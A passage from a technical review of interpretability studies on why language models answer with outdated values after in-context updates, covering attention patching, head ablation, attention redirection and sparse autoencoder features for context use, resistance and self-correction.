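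For example, a head that gives 12% of its attention to old values, 8% to the current value and the rest to other text has a share of 60%.

They averaged this share over all heads in the CICM dialogues about changed preferences and adjusted it for prompt length. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model answered with an old value than when it answered correctly, and the gap was largest in the late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 1.2 points, and its 95% interval (−0.5 to 2.8) included zero, although Llama also answered with an old value hundreds of times.

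The gap in Qwen is a correlation, so it doesn't show that attention caused the errors. Later heads might attend to an old value because earlier layers had already selected it. The failed dialogues were also far more likely to contain the user's ambiguous remark about still considering an old choice, which appeared in 507 of the 589 dialogues with old-value errors but only 75 of the 471 with correct answers. The comparison is therefore largely between dialogues with and without an extra mention of an old value, and adjusting for length doesn't remove that difference.

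A better-controlled comparison paired each conversation with one that had the same number of tokens but no conflicting update. In all five models with reliable controls, the update shifted attention towards the old value. Four of these models almost never answered with an old value in this test, so such a shift isn't enough to cause an error.

In *Diagnosing Retrieval Bias Under Multiple In-Context Knowledge Updates in Large Language Models*, Qiao, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 512 updates to the same fact. They found instead that when a model failed to give the latest value, its attention was spread more evenly over the candidates than when it succeeded. This partly fits attention drift, because attention spread evenly over hundreds of values would still go mostly to old ones. But they averaged attention over all the heads in a layer, or over all layers, which could hide a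 strong preference in a few heads.

### Replacing parts of the computation in Qwen

To test for causes, Guo and colleagues took 120 overwrite prompts that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and made a matching version of each that it got right. They did this by renaming the variable in the earlier assignments. A line such as `locker = 4417` might become `hangar = 4417`, while all the numbers, their positions and the question stayed the same. They then patched one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the gap between the current and old values' scores this recovered:

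| Replaced component | Mean recovery |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Residual stream, late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2% |
| Key of the current assignment | −21.3% |
| Keys of all the assignments | 11.1% |
| Query at the final position | 11.2% |
| Outputs of late MLPs | 13.2% |

The result for late layers helps locate the model's choice of answer but doesn't explain it. A late state may already contain the chosen answer, so copying the state may also copy the answer.

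*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports similar timing in a larger model, Qwen-72B, on a different task. The prompts differed only in the date for which the model had to answer, which determined whether it preferred an outdated or a current answer. Patching the date switched this preference. At the final token, the effect was about half its full size at layer 59 and 90% at layer 75. The experiment used only 20 items, all chosen because the date changed the model's answer.

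The keys in the overwrite test are more informative, because a key affects which positions a head reads from rather than what it copies. But the replacement keys for old assignments came from lines about another variable, so the 49.2% result shows that old lines compete because they match the variable in the question. It doesn't show why Qwen fails on some prompts and succeeds on others with the same number of old values.

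Replacing the current assignment's key made the error worse. In the successful version, that assignment was the only one to the variable, so the model didn't need to mark it as an update. The original key may have carried some information identifying the assignment as the latest, which the replacement removed, but Guo and colleagues didn't test this.

Models also seem to use different heads to choose among several values than to copy a single one. Guo and colleagues ranked Qwen's heads by how well they attended to the latest of several assignments, and then by how reliably they copied a value from prompts with only one assignment. Only two of the top eight heads in the first ranking were among the top sixteen in the second, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated. A head that reliably copies a single value may therefore contribute little to revision.

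### Removing heads in Pythia-160M

Pythia-160M has only 144 attention heads, so it was practical to test each one. When a value had been overwritten four times, the model answered 466 of 648 prompts correctly and gave an old value for 142. Guo and colleagues ranked the heads on one set of prompt pairs and tested them on another. Replacing 12 heads with their counterparts from successful runs had 81% of the effect of replacing all 144.

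Removing the heads that favoured old values corrected 38.4% of the errors in the test set. Removing random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers corrected 8.7% on average. This is good evidence that the selected heads contributed to the errors, though more than 60% of the errors remained. Results for the random sets varied widely, and removing the most effective set corrected around 30%, so part of the improvement could come from disrupting the model more generally.

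In the reverse test, removing the heads that favoured the current value turned 4% of correct answers into old-value errors, about the same as removing random heads (3%). Other heads may have compensated, or the selection method may have missed the heads that mattered.

The problem in two of the most influential heads seems to be where they read from. In head 2 of layer 8, the current assignment scored 1.86 higher than the best-scoring old one when the model answered correctly, but 6.31 lower when it answered with an old value. The head's attention to the current assignment fell from 57% to 8%. In the other head, it fell from 75% to 40%. The information each head could copy from the current assignment changed little between correct and incorrect answers.

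Guo and colleagues then replaced what 12 components in earlier layers contributed to that first head's key. This recovered 75% of the answer-score gap, compared with 6% for random components. The effect is surprisingly large, because the same head accounted for only 19% of the effect of replacing all the heads. The two figures may use different baselines, or the replaced components may also have affected the answer through other heads. Guo and colleagues note that the test doesn't establish that these components represent the order of the assignments.

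### Why an early repair does not last

If a weak key at the update caused the error, strengthening that key should fix it. Guo and colleagues tested this in Pythia-160M by replacing the update's key with its counterpart from a successful run. When the question came immediately after the update, the repair corrected 92.8% of failures. When the rest of the conversation came between them, it corrected only 8.7% of the same failures. Repairing the query instead corrected 77% and 6%, respectively.

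Later text can't change a key that the model has already computed, so the repair remained in place. But the later turns added a competing mention of the old value closer to the question. They also changed the distance to the update and may have changed the query. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

The 92.8% figure is less certain than the finding that the repair fails later on. In a related measurement, only 39 of 121 failures favoured the old value immediately after the update, while the other 82 came to favour it after more text. If the repair test used similar failures, the model should have answered many of them correctly without a repair when questioned immediately. However, a control that left the key unchanged corrected none, which suggests otherwise.

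Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, also found that old mentions regain influence. They studied eight models on dialogues in which users search for or book things such as restaurants and trains. They blocked attention to the first mention of the old or new value to measure how much a model's preference between the two depended on it. Right after an update, all eight models depended more on the new value's mention. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference and the other four depended more on the old value's mention. Those last four may still have preferred the new value, since later turns could have repeated it and made its first mention less important.

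In another test, Dokme and Heck kept an old sentence unchanged and varied only the final part of the dialogue, which either left the old value current or replaced it. Blocking the sentence lowered the log-odds of its value by 14.7 on average when the value was current, and by 6.3 when it was out of date. The models relied less on the sentence when it was outdated, but still used it.

They also examined 687 real failures in which Qwen-7B left a required detail out of a search. Only 38 fitted the pattern of a competing value winning. In 230, a probe found no sign that the model was tracking the detail. In another 197, the model was tracking it and favoured no competing value, but still left it out. The other 222 were unclear. These counts exclude searches that contained an outdated value, but they show that fixing the choice between values would leave many other errors in place.

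### The one-layer explanation

Guo and colleagues use a simplified one-layer transformer to explain how a model can return an old value even though the current one has not been lost. They assume all the assignments have the same content key, so only position affects their attention scores. They also assume that the model copies each value with probability equal to its attention weight, and that nothing changes the copied value afterwards.

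Suppose that $k$ old assignments have the same score $\mu$ and the current one has a score of $\mu + \Delta$. Considering only these assignments, and with the softmax temperature set to 1, the current value's share is

$$P_{\text{current}} = \frac{e^{\mu+\Delta}}{e^{\mu+\Delta} + k e^{\mu}} = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + k}$$

If the advantage is $\Delta = 2$, an illustrative number not measured from any model, the current value's share is about 65% with 4 old values, 32% with 16 and 10% with 64, since $e^2$ is about 7.4. Keeping a 90% share with $k$ old values would require an advantage of $\ln(9k)$, which rises from about 3.6 with 4 old values to 6.4 with 64.

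The formula also gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of $k$. The nearly straight middle of that curve resembles the roughly straight decline in accuracy that Wang and Sun found on the same scale. This is weak evidence, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

A fall in the current value's share isn't enough to cause an error in these experiments, though, because the models always gave their highest-scoring answer. With 64 old values, the current one has a share of 10%, but each old value has only about 1.4%, so a model that followed this example exactly would still be right. If the old values' scores vary, adding more of them makes it more likely that one will outscore the current value, because there are more chances for an unusually high score.

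Position can also give an old value the higher score. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which makes a head's attention score depend on distance through a sum of waves:

$$s(d) = \sum_b w_b \cos(d\theta_b + \psi_b)$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the question to the assignment, and each wave $b$ has its own strength $w_b$, frequency $\theta_b$ and starting point $\psi_b$. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single wave that repeats every ten tokens. If the current assignment is one token from the question and the old one is five tokens away, the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the current value. Moving both assignments five tokens further away reverses the odds.

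This example shows that the encoding doesn't guarantee more attention to the latest value. It doesn't predict how often real heads attend more to an old one, because they combine many waves and can learn other signals of order. Guo and colleagues found one Pythia head in which the scores were close. When the model made errors, the strongest old assignment scored an average of 0.26 higher than the current one, which corresponds to 1.3 times as much attention. The old assignments together got 60% of the head's attention, and the current one got 40%.

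*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tests a related kind of dilution, in which a prompt loses influence as the model writes a longer continuation. The experiment increased attention to the prompt by enough to offset its falling share if attention were uniform. This removed the loss of influence in untrained and briefly trained models, but some remained after fuller training. Adjusting each head separately overcorrected, making the prompt's influence grow. Dilution was therefore part of the cause, but how much a head attends to a text is an imperfect measure of how much information it takes from that text.

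### Redirecting attention

If attention to old values causes the errors, moving that attention to the current value should correct them. To test this, Guo and colleagues used a program called a parser, which finds the current and old values in each dialogue. For selected heads at the end of the prompt, they then added a bias $\beta$ to the attention scores at the current value's positions, $C$, and subtracted it at the old values' positions, $O$:

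$$s'_j = \begin{cases} s_j + \beta & \text{if } j \in C \\ s_j - \beta & \text{if } j \in O \\ s_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A bias of $\beta$ multiplies the ratio of attention on current information to attention on old information by $e^{2\beta}$. In five models, Guo and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each dialogue to reach a target ratio. For most of these models, the target was about 55 to 1, so a head with 40% of its attention on current information and 60% on old would need a bias of about 2.2. In the other two models, they used the same bias for every dialogue. They set up the method on 240 dialogues and tested it on the remaining 960.

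They compared this with a simple reminder, which added the parser's answer to the conversation just before the question:

| | Original accuracy | Redirected attention | Reminder | Old-value errors corrected by redirecting attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bias adjusted for each dialogue** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% | 678 of 711 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% | 514 of 541 |
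| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 407 of 455 |
| **Same bias for every dialogue** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 68.9% | 88.0% | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% | 13 of 491 |

The method preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already correct. Applying the same kind of bias at random positions had almost no effect, and reversing it lowered accuracy in every model. In the five models with an adjusted bias, applying it to randomly chosen heads also did not help on average. These comparisons are strong evidence that attention to the current and old values can control the answer.

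But the parser had already found the current value, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can find it without help. A system with such a parser could answer direct questions like these by returning the parser's output. The parser also depends on the dialogues' fixed wording and a known list of values, and the test dialogues used the same vocabulary and templates as the setup dialogues.

Half of the test dialogues contain an ambiguous remark about an old choice, which the parser ignores. In those dialogues, redirecting attention may partly make the model follow the researchers' interpretation instead of correcting a clear mistake.

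The reminder worked better than redirecting attention in all three Qwen models and in Mistral, but worse in both Llama models and Gemma. Karim and colleagues also found that repeating the current value greatly helped Qwen2.5-3B, but the Llama results show that a reminder isn't always enough. A reminder adds another mention of the current value but leaves the old ones in place.

In Qwen2.5-14B, Guo and colleagues chose heads by how much more they attended to old values on failures, and changing those heads corrected almost none of the failures. This is a problem for a simple version of the theory. In the five models with an adjusted bias, they instead chose heads by how much a small change in attention would affect the answer. The heads whose attention differs most on errors may therefore not be the ones that determine the answer. However, the 14-billion-parameter model also had fewer modified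 heads and a small fixed bias, so the two methods can't be compared cleanly. An earlier attempt on Qwen2.5-1.5B did no better than changing random heads.

Like steering, redirecting attention can make the right answer more likely without correcting the cause of the error. The results on seven models therefore support a narrower claim than the component tests in Qwen and Pythia. Guo and colleagues say the seven-model results don't establish a shared cause.

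### Stories in which no words state the new answer

Redirecting attention works only if some words in the context state the current value. When Ana moves her key from the tin to the drawer, a program can mark "drawer" as current and "tin" as old. But the condition about the side gate makes the right answer "can't tell", which appears nowhere in the text. *STALE* describes a related problem, "implicit conflict", in which a later observation invalidates an earlier memory without explicitly negating it. Detecting it requires inference from the context and common sense.

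Part of the attention account could still apply, because the sentences that support the old conclusion are still in the context and could together get more attention than a single late clue. But the one-layer model assumes that the answer can be copied from one position. It doesn't cover cases that require combining clues, such as the gate and Ben's visit, or the decoy and the hiding place that identify Uncle Ezra. If a model hasn't connected the clues, giving the late one more attention may not help.

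Dokme and Heck's blocking method could help separate these cases. In a mystery that the model gets wrong, researchers could block attention to the misleading evidence, such as the note that makes Rusty look guilty, and compare the result with blocking an unrelated passage of the same length. If the model named Ezra only when the note was blocked, it could already connect the clues to him, and the note had outweighed them. If it named another suspect or couldn't decide with the note blocked, it had probably not made the connection.

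## Sparse autoencoder features linked to revising an answer

Redirecting attention can't help when the text doesn't state the current answer, but changing a more general signal might. A sparse autoencoder's features could include such signals, for example one for following the context or one that marks what the model has just written as possibly wrong. If so, a model might fail to revise its answer because the wrong features are active, and researchers could test this by changing how active those features are.

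Several studies have found features that are more active when a model accepts a claim in its context, resists one, or reconsiders its own text. None of these studies tests old-value errors. The evidence that the features affect the answer ranges from strong to almost nonexistent.

### Following the context or trained knowledge

In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025) looked for features that control whether a model answers from the context or from what it learned in training. In one example, a passage says that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wrote the song "Shake It Off". When asked who wrote the song, the model can answer "Geoffrey Hinton" from the passage or "Taylor Swift" from training.

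Researchers first trained probes to distinguish passages that contradict what the model has memorised from passages that support it. In Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the probes worked best in the middle layers. The activations therefore contain some sign of the conflict before the model answers, although the probes may have partly detected implausible sentences.

Their steering method, SpARE, has three steps:

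1. Collect prompts with a conflict and divide them by whether the model answered from the passage or from training. Use the autoencoder to list the features active at the last token of each prompt.
2. Keep the features whose activity gives the most information about which answer the model gave. Put those that are more active before answers from the passage in a "context" group and the rest in a "memory" group.
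3. To steer towards trained knowledge, subtract the context features and add the memory features. To steer towards the passage, do the reverse.

The amounts depend on how active each feature already is. If $z_i$ is the current activity of feature $i$, and $c_i$ and $m_i$ are its usual levels in the context and memory groups (zero if it isn't in that group), steering towards trained knowledge uses

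$$z_i^- = \min(z_i, c_i), \qquad z_i^+ = \max(m_i - z_i, 0), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, W_{\text{dec}}(z^+ - z^-)$$

The first formula never subtracts more of a feature than is there, and the second only tops a feature up to its usual level. The strength $\alpha$ then scales the whole change. These are the results on NQSwap, a set of questions with false passages:

| | Answer from training, unsteered | Answer from training, steered towards it | Answer from passage, unsteered | Answer from passage, steered towards it |
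|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.6% | 47.5% | 42.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.2% | 43.8% | 41.7% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26.3% | 44.1% | 46.0% | 73.8% |

In Gemma, SpARE used less than 0.05% of the features in the six layers it changed. This is strong evidence that a small set of features can influence which source a model uses, as switching off memory and context heads also can. SpARE's gain over simpler methods is modest. With worked examples in the prompt showing which source to use, Llama-3-8B reached 43.7% and 73.4%, within about four points of SpARE.

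The features also seem to do more than choose between two answers already available to the model. Without steering, Llama-3-8B gave one of the two answers to about 69% of the questions. With steering, it gave the passage's answer to almost 78%, more than it could have reached by only switching from training answers to passage answers. Subtracting the features for one source was also not enough to bring out the other source's answer. When Zhao and colleagues did this without adding the other source's features, the model gave neither answer to any question, perhaps because the edit damaged the computation.

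SpARE doesn't help a model judge which source is right, because the researcher chooses which source to steer the model toward. The tests used short factual questions, so they don't show whether the same features affect a choice between two statements in the same context.

### Copying from retrieved documents

Many assistants search for documents and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for features linked to how Llama-3.1-8B uses such documents. They scored each feature by how often it was active before answers taken from the document, minus how often it was active before answers recalled from training. A feature active before 70% of the document answers and 20% of the recalled answers would score 0.5.

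They then amplified high-scoring features one at a time. Many of these features could change nearly every answer based on training into one based on the document. Changing document-based answers into training-based ones was harder, as it was with SpARE.

But an answer counted as a success if enough of its words matched the document, whether or not it was correct. In one example, the model recalls that Saint Helena was a port of the East India Company. The document is about the island's economy and doesn't answer the question, but steering changes the answer to "British government", a phrase in the document. The feature seems to promote copying, which would help a model use a relevant correction but could also make it repeat an irrelevant detail.

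Xin and colleagues also studied features that made the model refuse to answer. The original prompt told it to write "Unknown" if the document lacked the answer. When they changed the required word to "NULL", many features from layer 19 or earlier could still produce refusals, but those from later layers almost never could. The later features had apparently been promoting the word "unknown" rather than refusal itself. A feature that seems to signal "the old answer is wrong" could likewise be promoting a particular word, such as "actually", so researchers would need to vary the wording to tell which.

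Finally, they measured how steering affected four attention heads that copy information from the context. Amplifying features for using the document increased these heads' attention to the document. Amplifying features for refusal increased their attention to the word "Unknown" in the instructions, while amplifying random features had no clear effect. Features and attention could therefore both help explain the same failure to revise. A feature in an early layer could change which statement heads in later layers read, although nobody has found one that does this for updated facts.

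### A feature that predicts resistance

Sometimes a model should resist a claim in its prompt. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 9,261 situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands a wrapped present to the host of a birthday party, and the question is what the host should do. According to the study's reference source, people there don't usually open gifts immediately, but some versions of the prompt include the claim that they do.

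When the prompt named only the country, between 58% and 75% of the models' written answers matched the documented norm. When it also stated a false norm, only 16% to 43% did. The models mostly still had the right answer available. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B got right from the country alone, it resisted the false norm 25.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% when Arif and colleagues blocked attention from the answer to that norm.

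They next tested whether the models represent the conflict between the norm and the country. To do this, they compared vectors from four versions of each prompt:

$$I = h_{\text{country+norm}} - h_{\text{country}} - h_{\text{norm}} + h_{\text{neither}}$$

$I$ would be zero if the effects of the country and the norm simply added up, so a nonzero $I$ reflects how the model combines them. By the middle layers, $I$ differed between true and false norms in all three models. The average difference gives a direction that can serve as a conflict signal without using the models' answers. The strength of this signal predicted resistance moderately well in Qwen3.5-27B, with an AUC of 73%, but barely at all in Llama and Gemma, at 57.5%. A model can therefore contain a conflict signal that has little connection with its answer.

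In Qwen, a sparse autoencoder also isolated a single feature that predicted resistance with an AUC of at least 83%, compared with 91% or more for a probe on the full vector. Its activity depended on both the prompt and the answer that followed:

| Prompt | Answer | Share of cases with the feature active |
|---|---|---|
| No country or norm | Any | 0.2% |
| Country only | Any | 12% |
| Country and true norm | Follows the norm | 17% |
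| Country and true norm | Departs from it | 65% |
| Country and false norm | Doesn't resist | 37% |
| Country and false norm | Resists | 89% |

The feature seems to signal that Qwen is about to depart from the prompt, whether or not it should. It was active in 65% of the cases where Qwen went against a true norm, whereas a feature that detected false norms should seldom be active when the norm is true.

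Arif and colleagues then changed the feature while Qwen wrote 200 answers. Switching it off left the share of answers in which Qwen resisted at 46.2%. Switching it on raised the share to 49.5%, which was 3.5 points higher than when they switched on a random feature (95% interval, 0 to 7). Tripling the feature's strength didn't raise the share further. The interventions changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers but had little effect on whether Qwen resisted.

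Small changes to the prompt had far larger effects. Qwen's resistance rose from 48% to 91% when the user expressed doubt after stating the false norm, and fell to 5% when the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs.

One likely reason for the feature's weak effect is that it appears late, around layer 34. Erasing the norm's own vectors before layer 24 raised Qwen's resistance by 29.5 points, but erasing them after layer 36 raised it by only 7.5. By the time the feature appears, the model has already passed on much of the information from the norm, and many other directions may carry the decision, so changing one of them makes little difference.

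In Llama and Gemma, no single feature predicted resistance with an AUC above 66%. Their autoencoders reconstructed the vectors poorly, and even all the active features together predicted resistance slightly less well than the full vectors. So finding a clear "resist" feature in one model doesn't mean an autoencoder will find one in another.

### Features active before a model corrects itself

A model can also abandon an answer while still writing it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) produced this behaviour in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by steering models towards an irrelevant topic. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

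Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers, and in 3.8% of all steered answers its last attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models rarely restarted. Without steering, none of the 7,892 answers included a restart. This experiment gives the models no new information, so it doesn't test revision, but it does show what happens inside a model when it abandons something it has written.

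To find relevant features, McKenzie and colleagues had the model answer 38 questions, then shuffled the answers so that each followed the wrong question. They looked for features whose activity differed between the matched and shuffled pairs, and found 26. They originally called these "off-topic detectors", but dropped the name because about half were equally active or less active on off-topic text.

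The features' machine-written labels are also a poor guide. The feature whose activity differed most was labelled as transitions in definitions of technical terms. A feature labelled as expressions of dismay or realising a mistake was about equally active on both kinds of text.

In 146 answers where the model corrected itself, the 26 features were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in ordinary answers. Their activity began to fall shortly before the model wrote something like "wait, that's not right", but was still about twice the ordinary level afterwards. A second group of features, chosen because their labels mentioned things like apologies and mistakes, became more active as the correction approached and peaked just after it began.

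The first group was therefore active early enough to help trigger the correction. But these features could simply respond to strange text. The comparison was with ordinary answers that were correct from the start, so it doesn't show whether the features were more active in off-topic answers that the model corrected than in those it didn't.

Ablation is better evidence. When McKenzie and colleagues set all 26 features to zero, the share of answers with a restart fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, a reduction of 25%. The quality of first attempts barely changed. When they instead removed random features with similar levels of activity, the share was 7.9%. The 26 features therefore seem to contribute to restarts, although most restarts still occurred without them.

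The researchers had found the features using the same 38 questions they tested them on, so they repeated the test on 20 new ones. They report that removing features reduced successful corrections by 30% to 45%, but their figures for removing all 26 show a drop from 5.0% to 3.8%, or 24%. With about 240 answers in each condition, that is roughly 12 successful corrections compared with 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing only the features that were more active on off-topic text reduced corrections, and so did removing only the others. This is hard to explain if the group works as an off-topic detector.

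### How much the written text explains

A model may correct itself because it reads its own off-topic words, without detecting the steering at all. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue without steering:

| | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic beginning, no steering | 7.0% to 13.5% | About 95% |
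| Steering throughout, same questions | 2% to 3% | About 50% |

The written text alone was enough to trigger restarts, and the continued steering seems to have made them rarer and less successful. So the model can restart without monitoring its internal state for tampering. The 26 features could still play a role by helping the model process the off-topic text.

The researchers also tested why the model stays on topic after a correction, even though the steering continues. They scored how relevant the continuation was in three conditions. The average was 8.7 with no earlier text to build on, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 with the model's own text after a correction. Relevant text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the particular words of the correction or from a lasting internal change, but the experiment doesn't separate these.

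The researchers could also increase restarts without changing any features. When they told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the share of answers with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. Training the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also made restarts more common, but the restarts were no more likely to improve the answer. A feature that makes a model write "wait" more often may therefore do little to improve its accuracy.

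### Features for reflection

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from such words. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, and chose ten words typical of its reasoning, of the kind "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". They then scored each of 65,536 features by

$$\text{score}_i = p_i H_i^{0.7} - q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the feature's share of all feature activity near the chosen words, and $q_i$ is its share elsewhere. $H_i$ is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten words and close to 0 if it responds to only one, so a feature that only detects "however" gets a low score. The researchers examined the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 reflected uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

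Amplifying some of these features made the model reason for longer and sometimes improved its answers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the best score rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems. On MATH-500, a larger problem set, the highest score was 95.4%, compared with 93.2% without amplification. The researchers had picked most of the features for these tests by their results on MATH-500, so the gain on MATH-500 is probably overstated. Only 9 of the 46 features had improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point in the first round of tests.

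Galichin and colleagues didn't test whether the features help a model respond to a correction or a late clue. Longer reasoning may give the model more chances to use this new information, but the extra text could also support its first answer.

Their study also shows that whether an autoencoder finds a feature depends partly on the text used to train it. They found none of the 46 features in the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the features emerge when a model learns to reason at length. But when they kept the reasoning model and adapted the autoencoder using ordinary text, they again found none. Features appeared only when they used both the reasoning model and examples of reasoning, and then they found about half or more of the 46. A missing feature might therefore mean only that the autoencoder was trained on too few relevant examples.

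### Features for stories

Any features that help models revise conclusions about stories might overlap with the features that models use to process stories in general. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for these general features in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They rated texts from 1 to 5 for how much they focus on characters, how clearly they order events and how vividly they describe a world. They selected the features whose activity rose most consistently with the average rating, which gave 695 features in GPT-2, 2,529 in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama.

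The researchers removed each model's set of features and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token in 394 other texts. Predictions worsened more for more story-like texts, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.86. When they removed random sets of the same size, the correlations were close to zero. In Gemma and Llama, removing the selected features also made generated text less story-like.

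Removing the features affected understanding as well as writing. The models became worse at choosing the right ending for a four-sentence story and at answering questions about personal narratives, but showed no comparable drop on elementary science questions. However, Liu and colleagues drew the random sets used for comparison from all the features, without matching them for activity. Removing the random sets may have eliminated much less of the models' activity, so the comparison probably overstates how distinctive the selected features are.

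The study supports a causal role for large groups of features in processing stories, but it doesn't identify a feature that tracks whether an earlier conclusion still holds. Choosing an ending requires following events, but the stories didn't need to contain a late sentence that overturned what came before. The groups are also very mixed. Some feature labels fit the study's categories, such as one for expressions of personal growth and emotional experiences, but others describe grammar and syntax.

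### The claim about a conditional-reasoning detector

These studies let us judge a more specific explanation of why models fail to revise: that a feature for detecting conditional reasoning is suppressed or absent. In Ana's story, this feature would activate when the model reads that Ben can only get in if someone has left the side gate open. It would then help later layers connect the gate with Ben's visit. If the feature stayed inactive, the model might keep its conclusion that Ben will feed the cat.

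Some sparse autoencoder features appear to be linked to revising an answer. One GPT-2 feature, for example, has a machine-written label that associates it with conditional phrases. The feature might respond to the word "if", to the grammar of the clause, or to the dependence between two events. It would detect conditional reasoning only if it responded to that dependence, and even then the model might not use it to update a conclusion.

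A feature that responds only to grammar couldn't distinguish the library and textbook sentences in Belief-R. Other revisions involve no conditional phrase. "This morning Ana moved the key to the desk drawer" shouldn't activate a feature that detects conditionals, and the details that point to Uncle Ezra needn't contain an "if". The feature's inactivity couldn't explain a failure to revise in these cases unless it responded to something much broader than its label suggests.

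GPT-2 is also a poor model for testing the claim. Liu and colleagues left it out of their story-completion and question-answering tests because it performed close to chance. If a model rarely draws the right conclusion from a short story, its errors can't show why a capable model fails to revise its conclusion.

No published study appears to have compared conditional-reasoning features in stories where a model revises its answer and stories where it doesn't, so the claim is untested. The research on the "resist" feature used the closest method, comparing the feature's activity in answers that followed a claim and answers that rejected it. It also shows why a difference in activity wouldn't be enough to confirm the claim. The feature was more than twice as likely to be active when Qwen resisted a false norm, yet switching it off didn't change how often Qwen resisted.

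Errors on overwritten facts already have a better-supported explanation. In several small models, Guo and colleagues corrected most old-value errors by redirecting attention, without adding or restoring any feature for conditional reasoning. A detector would be more relevant to cases like the side gate, where the model has to infer that a new condition matters. It might act through attention, as the features for using documents seem to, by making later heads attend to the new condition, but this is so far only a guess.

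Calling the detector "suppressed" rather than "absent" also implies that the model has learned a working detector, but something keeps it inactive in the stories the model gets wrong. Restoring its activity should then help, whereas a model that never learned the detector would need training to acquire it. Finding the feature inactive doesn't by itself show which is true, or whether the feature has anything to do with the error.

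## What an inactive feature can and cannot show

Suppose a feature with a label about conditional phrases stays at zero when a model reads the condition about the side gate, and the model still answers that Ben will feed the cat. It is tempting to conclude that the model never reasoned about the gate. But the feature could be inactive for other reasons:

- The label is wrong, and the feature responds to certain words instead of to conditional reasoning.
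- A narrower feature, such as one for gates and doors, represents the condition instead.
- The autoencoder never learned a feature for conditional reasoning, although the model can do it.
- The information is spread over many features, or in a part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

In any of these cases, the model may have represented the condition and gone wrong later.

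### Features that respond to words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features that seem to detect reasoning really do. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they compared each feature's activity on worked reasoning and on ordinary web text, then selected the 100 features with the largest standardised differences.

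For each feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into the web text. Depending on the combination, this made between 45% and 90% of the features more active. That range includes effects as weak as a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in average activity. In the 14 combinations covered by the main results, between 23 and 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. They classified each feature by whichever way of inserting tokens worked best, which raises the figures.

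They then examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. Gemini 3 Pro proposed a pattern that each feature might detect, then looked for counterexamples to the claim that the feature detected reasoning. It wrote texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and it reworded passages of reasoning while keeping their meaning. A rewording counted as a counterexample only if the feature's peak activity fell below 5% of its highest level on the original passages. Gemini found counterexamples of both kinds for every feature and classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

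The rewordings matter most here because they kept the reasoning in the text, yet the feature almost stopped activating. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary text, because Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature and could stop after three successes of each kind. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, so the tests might miss a feature that connects distant parts of a story. Ma and colleagues measured how features respond to text that contains reasoning, but didn't check whether the model drew the right conclusion from it.

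They also offer a mathematical reason why an autoencoder might learn a word instead of the reasoning that goes with it. Suppose that the activation on a passage of reasoning is

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is a random vector that varies from passage to passage over $k-1$ other directions. The sparsity penalty $\lambda$ shrinks each entry of the code by $\lambda/2$ and sets entries smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps $a - \lambda/2$. The rest is spread thinly over many entries, and the expected total of their squares after shrinking is at most

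$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

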